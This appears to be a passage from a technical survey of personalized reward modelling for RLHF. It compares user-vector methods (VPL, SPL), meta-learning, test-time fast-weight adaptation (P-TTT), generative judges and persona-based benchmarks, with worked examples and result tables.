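Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often produces a vector with no information about the user. The encoder returns nearly the same distribution for everyone and the decoder learns to ignore it, so VPL becomes a static scalar model with an unused input. This failure, called posterior collapse, also occurs in other models with the same structure.

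They argue that the encoder has trouble extracting a preference from long and noisy texts, so the vector is of little use early in training, and that the decoder can fit the average preference without it because it already sees the whole prompt and response. The KL penalty then removes whatever signal remains, and it doesn't need to be strong to do so. Placing Nadia at +1 and Tom at −1 on one entry of the vector, with a variance of 1, adds a penalty of 0.5β for each of them, and the largest β in these tests was 0.00003. A penalty that small could decide the outcome only if the decoder was getting almost nothing from the vector.

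In one experiment, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in each user's pairs to create a fictitious user with opposite tastes, then ran the swapped pairs through the encoder. In a working model, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same, while a collapsed model's output barely changed.

Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave this way. An extra loss compares the directions of the two means:

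½ × [1 + cos(mean, mean after swapping)]

It is 0 when the means point in opposite directions and 1 when they are identical. A similar term keeps the variances alike. SPL also passes z through a series of learned transformations so that its distribution can have several peaks, unlike a normal distribution. Information that reverses when the labels are swapped controls the shifts in these transformations, and information that stays the same controls the scaling. The decoder then uses z to scale and shift its representation of the text.

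The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model. An entry of the vector counts as active if its mean varies noticeably between users.

| Model | UF-P-2 accuracy (%) | UF-P-2 active entries (%) | UF-P-4 accuracy (%) | UF-P-4 active entries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley-Terry | 62.6 | none | 57.4 | none |
| VPL | 62.7 | 91 | 57.1 | 0 |
| SPL | 63.7 | 97 | 62.2 | 96 |

On the dataset with four users, SPL prevented the collapse and gained about five points. On the dataset with two users, nearly all the entries in VPL's user vector were active, but its accuracy was the same as the shared model's. A vector can therefore vary between users without helping to predict their preferences, perhaps because it reflects which texts each user happened to compare.

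The ablation gives little evidence that the swap loss itself helps. Without it, the other two components scored 62.1% on UF-P-4, compared with 62.2% for the full method. The transformations still used the swapped labels, though, so the general idea of swapping may matter more than this particular loss. SPL was also robust to noise. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 61.4% with a quarter of the labels flipped, compared with 61.6% on clean data. With only two to four pairs per user, however, SPL beat the shared model by just 1.2 points.

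Wang and colleagues suggest that user vectors also do poorly because compressing a complex history into one vector may discard fine detail. Suppose Nadia wants short answers on household matters and detailed ones on everything else. An encoder that averages over pairs can keep this pattern only if it records the topic and the choice together for each pair before averaging. But compression can't explain VPL's failure on UF-P-2, because that dataset has only two users and one binary value would be enough to tell them apart. The difficulty there was getting the right information into the vector.

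VPL sometimes works. Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with PReF on their 84 simulated users, and it scored 78% after five answers and 80% after both ten and 20. PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%. The paper calls these figures prediction quality in one place and win rates in another, but PReF leads from ten answers onward on either reading. Traits such as formality and length are easy to detect in a text, which may be why VPL's encoder worked here.

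### Learning where to start

A third way to get a user's weights is meta-learning, which aims to find starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to almost any user. For each training user, the system takes one or more gradient steps from the starting weights on some of that user's pairs, measures the loss on the user's other pairs, and changes the starting weights to reduce that loss.

Suppose the starting weights in the two-feature example are (0.4, 0), a mild preference for brevity. After one step of size 1 on the average Bradley-Terry loss over the three pairs, Nadia's weights are (0.80, 0.20) and Tom's are (−0.20, −0.30). Their margins on the bread pair are 0.80 and −0.20, compared with 0.50 and −0.50 if the weights had started at zero. The starting point makes it easier to fit people with typical tastes and slows adaptation to others, which is sensible when there are only a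 few pairs and most people resemble Nadia.

Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai and colleagues introduced in January 2026, applies this idea to reward models. Wang and colleagues describe it as starting from a meta-learned point and tuning a small set of personal parameters that combine shared reward functions. It is therefore closely related to RFM and PReF. Wang and colleagues suspect that having so few personal parameters limits how complex a preference it can represent.

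### Writing labels into temporary weights

Wang and colleagues propose preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT). Every transformer layer has a feed-forward block, which expands a token's hidden state into a longer list of numbers k, then multiplies k by a matrix W to produce its output. P-TTT uses W as its fast weights and adapts it in every sixth layer.

For each demonstration, the procedure has three steps:

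1. The model reads the prompt with the chosen response and, separately, with the rejected one. At the last token of each response, it records the list k. These two lists, k⁺ and k⁻, are called keys, and each one summarises a whole response.
2. The system updates the matrix: W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ. The vector v is a learned projection of the scalar head's weights, so it represents a direction associated with higher scores, and η is a step size of 0.5.
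3. After processing every demonstration, the system removes them all from the input. The model reads the new prompt and a response as usual, but uses the updated W at the last token. The scalar head then returns the score.

The update is a step of gradient descent on the objective −v · W(k⁺ − k⁻), which is lower when the matrix W maps chosen responses in the direction of v and rejected ones in the opposite direction. Because the objective is linear in W, its gradient has the form given in step 2, and the update needs no backpropagation (the compute-heavy backward pass of ordinary training). Before deployment, the model learns to produce keys that make these updates useful through ordinary training with the Bradley-Terry loss.

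A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the keys have two entries, let the head's weights be (0.6, 0.8), and let v be the same as the head. Take only Nadia's choice about the router, with k⁺ = (1, 0.2) for the short answer and k⁻ = (0.2, 0.6) for the detailed one. The difference is (0.8, −0.4), and the update adds this matrix to W:

[0.24  −0.12]
[0.32  −0.16]

Suppose the short bread answer has the key (0.9, 0.3) and the detailed answer has the key (0.3, 0.6). For the short answer, the added matrix changes the block's output by (0.18, 0.24), which the head turns into 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.30. The output for the detailed answer does not change, so the margin in favour of the short answer rises by 0.3.

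Tom's label swaps k⁺ and k⁻, so the difference becomes (−0.8, 0.4), every number in the added matrix changes sign, and the margin falls by 0.3.

### Why the correction reverses

In a model with one such block, the change in the margin between answers A and B is

change = η (head · v) × Σ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻) · (k_A − k_B)

The sum measures how closely the difference between the new answers resembles the differences between the user's chosen and rejected answers. Each label determines only the sign of its own term, so swapping all the labels exactly reverses any effect the demonstrations have on the margin. Training cannot remove this property.

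Wang and colleagues prove the result for a single transformer block. Their models adapt several layers, and the output of one adapted layer passes through further nonlinear layers before it reaches the head, so the reversal is only approximate in these models. They also prove that a new response's score rises if it resembles a chosen response and falls if it resembles a rejected one. This second proof assumes that one past response matches the new one and that the contributions of all the others cancel out, which will rarely be true of real demonstrations.

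The reversal also applies to the correction, but not necessarily to the ranking. If the unadapted margin for the short bread answer is 0.2, Nadia's margin becomes 0.5 and Tom's −0.1, and both rankings are right. If it is 0.8, the margins become 1.1 and 0.5, and the short answer still ranks first for Tom. If his other two demonstrations gave the same key difference as the first, the correction would be −0.9 and his margin would be −0.1, which is enough to reverse his ranking.

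Because the formula sums the demonstrations rather than averaging them, 40 consistent demonstrations would produce ten times the correction of four. All the published tests used four. With a longer history, the correction could outweigh the model's general quality score unless the developer reduced the step size.

The formula also shows that fast weights resemble user vectors. The matrix W is large, but its change is always v multiplied by one list of numbers, the sum of the key differences. Only that list depends on the user in an adapted layer, so a service could store it in place of the whole matrix. P-TTT therefore also compresses a user's history, though into one long vector per adapted layer. In the single-block case, it is also a version of the one-layer network that Sun and colleagues analysed, and it has the same difficulty recovering the strength of a preference from binary labels.

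### Fast weights against the alternatives

Wang and colleagues compared nine methods on the same two small language models they used to measure flip rates. Besides the methods described so far, the table includes Group Preference Optimization (GPO), an earlier method that also encodes a user's history, and In-Place TTT, which updates the same kind of fast weights but with an objective designed for predicting text. Each figure is the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over three runs.

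| Method | UF-P-2, Qwen 0.5B | UF-P-4, Qwen 0.5B | PersonalLLM, Qwen 0.5B | UF-P-2, Llama 1B | UF-P-4, Llama 1B | PersonalLLM, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley-Terry | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 58.5 | 50.0 |
| Demonstrations in the input | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| Written summary (PLUS) | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 58.7 | 50.8 |
| GPO | 50.5 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 56.6 | 50.1 |
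| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| SPL | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 59.2 | 50.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 70.7 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| In-Place TTT | 50.3 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 49.5 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |

P-TTT scored highest in every column, beating the best alternative by 3.9 points on average. Meta Reward Modeling was usually second. Both methods adjust parameters using an objective that contains the labels, while the methods that rely on a network to interpret the labels mostly scored close to the shared model. This pattern supports the earlier diagnosis that the other models failed to use the labels.

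The flip rate also supports this, averaging 77.8% for P-TTT and 14.05% for models with the demonstrations in their input. Random guessing doesn't explain P-TTT's flips, because its accuracy on UF-P-2 is too high. Some of the predictions that didn't flip may have had a large margin before adaptation.

In the Qwen version, accuracy depended on both the preference objective and when the weights were updated and applied. When the researchers replaced the preference objective with the text-prediction one, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 50.1% on UF-P-2 and also returned to about the shared model's level on the other two datasets. When they kept the preference objective but updated and applied the weights at every token of a response, accuracy was 59.5% on UF-P-2, 50.2% on UF-P-4 and 53.7% on PersonalLLM. Adding the demonstrations back to the input alongside the fast weights changed accuracy by less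 than half a point, so the weights seem to hold all the information the model could use from the demonstrations.

The gains would probably be smaller among people who agree more often. P-TTT led the shared model by about six points on UF-P-4, compared with 25 on UF-P-2. The shared model scored about 62% on Kim and Kim's version of UF-P-2, so the two versions must contain different mixtures of pairs. SPL's scores in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

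It is also unclear how well P-TTT handles new users. UF-P-2 has two simulated users and UF-P-4 has four, and the same users appear in training and testing, so the model only has to recognise which one it is dealing with. In PersonalLLM, half of the 2,000 test samples come from 20 new users, but the paper reports only a single accuracy for the whole test set.

The table doesn't include RFM, PReF or ICRM, and no model in it has more than about a billion parameters. RFM and PReF use logistic regression on learned features, which is the simplest way to make predictions depend on the labels. Swapping all the labels exactly reverses the predicted preferences. Meta Reward Modeling's results suggest that this approach might do well.

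P-TTT was the fastest of the three methods the researchers timed. It scored a batch of 32 samples in 2.4 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the model and dataset. Models with the demonstrations in their input took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long, because they processed the extra text with every response. Fine-tuning the whole model for three steps on each user's pairs took six to ten times as long.

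## Generative judges and tests with user profiles

A generative judge is a language model that reads both bread answers together and gives its verdict in text, whereas the models described so far give each response a number. It is already trained to follow instructions, so a developer can switch from Nadia to Tom by changing a few lines of the prompt. In tests from 2025 and 2026, this worked very well when the prompt contained only the facts relevant to the question, but much less well when the judge had to find those facts in a long profile or infer them from past choices.

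### How a judge compares two answers

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) uses a typical judging prompt, which contains a description of the user, a question, and two responses labelled A and B. The judge must identify the parts of the description relevant to the question, consider how well each response fits them, and choose between the responses. It returns its reasoning followed by one letter. With a shorter version of the prompt, it returns only the letter.

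Nadia's three labelled pairs could replace the description. The judge might then write that she chose the short answer each time and that response A is the shorter one here. The judge has the advantage of putting the preference into words before ranking anything, whereas a scalar model given the same pairs has to infer and apply the preference in a single pass. The judge can also compare the two lengths directly, which a scalar model can't do because it scores each answer separately.

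A judge that receives no information about the user has the same limit as a static scalar model, apart from random variation in its output.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, so a developer has to convert a judge's pairwise verdicts into scores. One way is to compare each response with all the others and use its share of wins. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, so if each verdict takes 300 tokens of reasoning, the judge writes 8,400 tokens, whereas a scalar model only has to compute eight scores. A response's share of wins also depends on which other responses are in its group, so shares can't be compared between groups.

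A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons to pick one of 16 answers to show a user, though one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

Judges also often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge's log-odds for the short answer about bread are 0.8 when it judges for Nadia, plus 1 if that answer comes first and minus 1 if it comes second. With the short answer first, the log-odds are 1.8 and the judge gives it a probability of 86%. With the short answer second, they are −0.2 and the probability is 45%, so the judge picks the detailed one. Asking in both orders and averaging the log-odds recovers 0.8, but requires twice as many judgements. *Personalized RewardBench* instead shuffles the order at random. This prevents a judge from gaining by always choosing the first response, but it doesn't correct the verdict on any single pair.

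The log-odds could be used directly as a margin, but they are a poor measure of preference strength when the judge writes out its reasoning before choosing. The reasoning has already determined the choice by then, so the probability of the chosen letter is usually close to 1.

A judge can also rate one response at a time. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) prompts a small language model to rate a response from 1 to 5 on a quality such as humour, then averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model gives 40% to a rating of 3, 55% to 4 and 5% to 5, the score is 3.65, which reflects its near-even split between 3 and 4. Scoring takes a single pass because the rating is the next token. However, the model rates the response without comparing it to the competing one or writing any reasoning.

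### Past choices in the prompt

The simplest way to tell a judge about a user is to paste in the user's past choices. SynthesizeMe (Ryan et al., 2025) first has a language model explain those choices and check its explanations against them. It then writes a persona from the explanations that pass and adds the most informative past choices as examples. This check would not help much with Nadia, because "prefers short answers" and "dislikes bulleted lists" may both fit all three of her choices. The check can separate them only if some pair of answers differs in length but not in the use of bullets, or the reverse.

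Few-shot comparative regression, a 2025 method from the US company Kitware, uses the examples in the judge's prompt differently, to show how to use a rating scale. The judge rates the competing responses side by side on named attributes such as verbosity, and the system picks the response whose ratings are closest to a target set for the user. If Nadia's target for verbosity is 1 and Tom's is 4, the same ratings can lead to opposite choices. The method replaces the ranking step, but it doesn't infer Nadia's preferences, so someone still has to supply her targets.

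Thonet and colleagues tested how well judges use raw choices. Their DnD dataset has ten fantasy characters, who each choose between three actions in a given situation. ELIP has eight simulated users, who each choose between four answers to a question. They differ in whether they want answers to be child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal in tone. GPT-4o labelled all the choices. The judges' prompts contained all of one user's training choices, 64 for DnD and 50 for ELIP. The table gives accuracy on new questions in August 2025.

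| Method | DnD, Llama 3.2 3B (%) | DnD, Phi-4-Mini (%) | ELIP, Llama 3.2 3B (%) | ELIP, Phi-4-Mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Judge with all choices in the prompt | 40.9 | 45.5 | 26.8 | 30.0 |
| Judge that first describes the user | 38.0 | 43.7 | 33.0 | 37.5 |
| Scalar model fine-tuned for each user | 62.6 | 63.9 | 70.9 | 72.0 |

Given fifty labelled choices, the Llama judge scored less than two points above guessing on ELIP. Having the judge write a description of the user first improved its score on ELIP but lowered it on DnD. A scalar model trained on the same choices did far better, but needed a separate training run for every user.

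Thonet and colleagues blame the answer format, because the judge had to reply with the number of its chosen option, which is unlike the text that language models learn to write. Two other results support this. The Llama judge was right on only 41.9% of the ELIP training questions, although the prompt should have contained the answers. And when the same Llama model read the same choices and wrote its own answer to a new ELIP question, a judge preferred that answer to an unpersonalised one 66.3% of the time, so the model had learned something about the user that it could not express by picking a number.

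The result may not apply to large judges, since both models here were small. However, two larger models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also failed in the tests by Barreto and colleagues, though some raters in those tests cared about properties that are hard to notice in a few pairs of texts, such as the number of adverbs.

### Two hundred facts about one user

EVALUESTEER, released in October 2025, states the user's views and tastes outright, so models don't have to infer anything from choices. However, it mixes the relevant views and tastes with many others.

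Ghate and colleagues took 18 sets of answers from real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, family and immigration. They combined each with 16 sets of style preferences, covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, to make 288 user profiles. A full profile has about 200 statements about values, such as "God is not important in my life", and four about style. For each of 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote responses that took opposite sides on one value, then rewrote them in different styles. Each profile and question has four styles and six kinds of pair, which gives 288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 pairs.

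The responses express different values in four of the six kinds of pair and differ only in style in the other two. The test included four judges and two scalar models. The best result came from GPT-4.1-Mini when it reasoned step by step and was prompted to put values before style. It was right on 73.5% of pairs for most styles, and on 75.1% for the group of users it predicted best. Accuracy was above 99% when the prompt contained only the relevant facts.

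That comparison exaggerates the effect of the long profile. The 99% is largely a result of selection, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given only the relevant facts. It does show that the pairs have clear answers, so most of the 25-point gap must come from failing to find the right statement or to give it enough weight.

Reasoning helped GPT-4.1-Mini by five or six points when the profile included values. In one example, it quoted the statement about God and then chose a response that acknowledged secular alternatives. Without reasoning, it had chosen one that affirmed faith. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve with reasoning. Neither did Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the researchers had turned off its built-in thinking and capped its output at 800 tokens. These scores are for judges from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones that may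 score higher.

### Scalar models with the same profiles

The two scalar models, both from the Skywork series, received the same profiles without special training. The appendix gives their accuracy, shown here beside the best judge's.

| Information about the user | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Skywork-Qwen-3-8B (%) | GPT-4.1-Mini with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 46 | about 45 | not tested |
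| Values only | about 50 | about 53 | 67.4 |
| Style only | 58.0 | 59.8 | 60.5 |
| Both, no priority given | 57.1 | 62.7 | 70.8 |
| Both, values first | 56.2 | 62.0 | 73.5 |
| Both, style first | 58.6 | 62.9 | 61.6 |

These figures are for pairs that vary in length, the quality on which Nadia and Tom disagree. The appendix gives almost identical averages for confidence and reading difficulty, to within a hundredth of a point. That would be very unlikely if the researchers had measured each separately, so the numbers are probably an average over several styles. Accuracy for warmth was three or four points lower.

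Four sentences about style raised the scalar models' accuracy by about 12 and 15 points, so context can steer at least some scalar models. This agrees with the earlier finding by Pitis and colleagues that static models can follow a written criterion.

The gain is also larger than it looks. The answer key seems to put values first whenever the two responses express different ones. A model that followed style perfectly but had no information about values would then score 67%, getting the two style-only kinds of pair right and half of the other four. Compared with that, scores of 58% and 60% are fairly good, and GPT-4.1-Mini scored only slightly higher with the same information. The key may also explain why GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy fell to 61.6% when the prompt told it to put style first, since following that instruction would lose marks whenever style and values favored different responses.

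Values were much harder for the scalar models. The value statements alone added only about four and seven points, even though values decide two thirds of the pairs. A style preference applies to every question, but a scalar model has to find the one relevant value among 200 statements in a single pass. Context length doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because the models still favoured style when style and values conflicted after Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements of each kind. With the full profile and no stated priority, the models chose the response in the preferred style over the one with the preferred values by an average of 33 percentage points, and Skywork-Qwen did so by 47.

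The advantage of generative judges seems to depend on their size. With both kinds of information and no stated priority, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each scored 61.3% without reasoning, slightly below Skywork-Qwen's 62.7%. Reasoning raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score to 62.8% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's to 55.4%. A developer limited to models of about eight billion parameters would have gained little or nothing from a judge on this test and paid more for each comparison.

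### Short personas

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares more scalar models with generative judges, and gives every model an explicit persona with details such as the user's occupation, personality and habits. The benchmark has 8,298 pairs of answers. Nine people judged which answer suited the persona better and was more helpful. Most easy pairs contain a personalised answer and a generic one. The hard pairs contain two personalised answers, and the human judges agreed only moderately on which was better. Some questions come from the persona's interests, and others are general questions that the researchers matched to the persona.

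| Model | Type | Persona-specific, easy (%) | Persona-specific, hard (%) | General questions (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 90.6 | 69.1 | 83.2 | 80.0 |
| o1-preview | Judge | 95.5 | 69.6 | 82.5 | 79.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 85.2 | 70.2 | 82.3 | 79.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 83.7 | 67.8 | 81.6 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Judge | 81.4 | 62.0 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
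| ArmoRM | Scalar | 54.2 | 55.7 | 72.9 | 64.8 |

The best scalar model finished one point behind the best judge overall. On the easy persona-specific pairs, it trailed GPT-4.1 by about five points and o1-preview by ten, but it matched both on the hard ones. Among models with around seven billion parameters, the scalar model RM-Mistral beat the judge Qwen2.5 by six points. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary chat models, unlike GPT-4.1-Mini in EVALUESTEER, plausibly because a short persona contains little to search for.

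These scores are weaker evidence of steering than they appear, since a model can do well by scoring longer answers higher. Tao and colleagues used another scalar model to estimate how verbose each answer was. On the easy persona-specific pairs, choosing the more verbose answer was right 84% of the time, almost as often as INF-ORM was. ArmoRM, whose designers removed its bias towards length, scored close to chance on the same pairs. Removing that bias may explain the low score, though nobody has tested this. A real user like Nadia, who wants a short answer that also suits her circumstances, would be a hard case for any model that relied on length.

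Comparing results with and without the persona would separate steering from such general preferences. Tao and colleagues made this comparison only for the judges, which did consistently better with the persona. It is therefore unknown how much the scalar models gained from it.

When the judges received search results from the user's history instead of the persona, most did about as well as they had with no information at all. In one case, a user from the cold northeast of China asked what to eat after skiing, and the search returned notes about a fat-loss diet but nothing about where the user came from.

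### A benchmark that leaves the user out

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, includes newer judges. Gemini 3 Flash got its best score, the 75.94% quoted near the start, on lifestyle questions. The main results, including this score, leave the user's profile out of the input, so they measure how often a model picks the answer that suits a user it knows nothing about, not whether the model can be steered.

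The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that was meant to cover those points and another that was meant to avoid them. When judging without a profile, Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.6% on average over the three subject areas, the scalar model InternLM2-7B 70.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.5%, and GPT-5.1 67.7%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage as a judge because it wrote both answers.

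Models can score above 50% without knowing the user because no question is paired with a second user who wants the opposite. Many of the points are things that most people would want, such as advice on how to talk to a supervisor when the question is about a problem with that supervisor. The chosen answers are also somewhat better in general, since human raters gave them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones about 4.4. Even simple classifiers that saw only style features, such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the", reached 61% to 65% after training on part of the benchmark. A score of 68% is therefore less impressive than its distance from 50% suggests.

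In a separate test, the researchers added a user profile to the prompt, consisting of ten earlier questions from the same user and the background the user gave for each. This lowered accuracy for both scalar and generative models. The researchers attribute the drop to a mismatch with training, which used only prompts and responses. That explanation fits the scalar models better than the general-purpose judges, which routinely handle long and varied prompts. For the judges, a more likely cause is that ten old questions on other subjects are weak evidence of what the user wants now, and may distract from the current question.

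A separate language model, the planner, was then trained to read the profile and the new question and list the points the user would probably want covered. When the reward models received this list instead of the raw profile, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without a profile. With the true list, Gemini 3 Flash reached between 97.8% and 99.1%, though high accuracy was almost guaranteed because the same model had used the same list to write the answers. Still, the results together indicate that the difficulty is in inferring a criterion from the user's history, since the models apply a criterion well once they have it.

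Training reward models with a description of the user gave mixed results. The researchers trained five designs on data from Chatbot Arena, with and without a persona that a language model wrote from each user's earlier questions. The table shows their average accuracy on the benchmark across the three subject areas.

| Design | Llama 3B, no persona (%) | Llama 3B, persona (%) | Llama 8B, no persona (%) | Llama 8B, persona (%) |
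|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| PAL (a mixture of shared preference types) | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| SynthesizeMe, adapted | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |

The persona usually helped the larger model and often hurt the smaller one. In the Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe rows, the version without a persona still received some other context about the user, so those rows show only what the persona added to that context. The SynthesizeMe rows are also a poor test of the original method, which writes prompts from a user's labelled choices. The benchmark has one question per user and no record of past choices, so the adapted version fed an encoded persona to a trained scalar model.

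Accuracy on this benchmark only roughly predicts how useful a reward model will be. Six scalar models each picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and a judge with the user's true list graded the picks. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and those grades was 0.26. InternLM2-1.8B, for example, had the lowest accuracy of the six but made the second-best picks. The correlation was only 0.09 for two older personalised benchmarks, but with six models all of these correlations are weak evidence.

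### Combining language models with scalar scores

The planner suggests a practical division of labour in which a language model does the slow work of interpreting the user and a scalar model then quickly scores any number of answers. If the interpretation depends only on the user, as a persona does, a service can reuse it for every question. The planner's list also depends on the question, so each question needs a new list, but the same list can be used to score all 16 candidates in best-of-N sampling.

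Thonet and colleagues divide the work differently in their own reward model, FaRM. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire that all users will answer and proposes 20 qualities on which the answers differ. A small language model rates every answer on each quality with the weighted average described earlier. The system then fits one weight per quality to each user's choices, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options:

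P(user picks answer j) = exp(w · φⱼ) / Σₖ exp(w · φₖ)

Here φⱼ is the list of ratings for answer j, w is the user's list of weights, and the sum runs over all the answers. If Nadia's weight for brevity is 0.5, and the short and detailed bread answers have brevity ratings of 4.6 and 1.8 but equal ratings otherwise, the margin is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. That gives the short answer an 80% chance of being chosen.

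FaRM is closely related to the user-vector methods but uses named qualities instead of learned features. Like them, it cannot ignore the user's choices, as the judges in the same study seem to have done. With Phi-4-Mini, it scored 69.4% on DnD and 75.3% on ELIP, compared with 63.9% and 72.0% for the fine-tuned scalar model. Fitting the weights for all eight ELIP users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas fine-tuning the scalar models took around 50 minutes on a specialised chip. Accuracy on ELIP held up with as few as 16 choices. However, FaRM saves time only in training, since rating one new answer on 20 qualities takes 20 passes through the small language model, compared with one for an ordinary scalar model. Like any fixed list of criteria, FaRM's list may also leave out what a user cares about.

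A third arrangement uses a scalar model for most pairs and calls a judge only for the doubtful ones. If the judge writes 300 tokens per verdict and handles a tenth of the pairs, the average falls to about 30 tokens per pair. Calling the judge only when the scalar margin is small is unsafe for personalisation. Suppose a static model gives the short bread answer a margin of 3 because most people prefer it. The system would never call the judge, so Tom would get the wrong ranking even if the judge could have predicted his preference. A better rule would call the judge when the two answers differ in a way that users are known to disagree about, such as length, even if the scalar margin is large.
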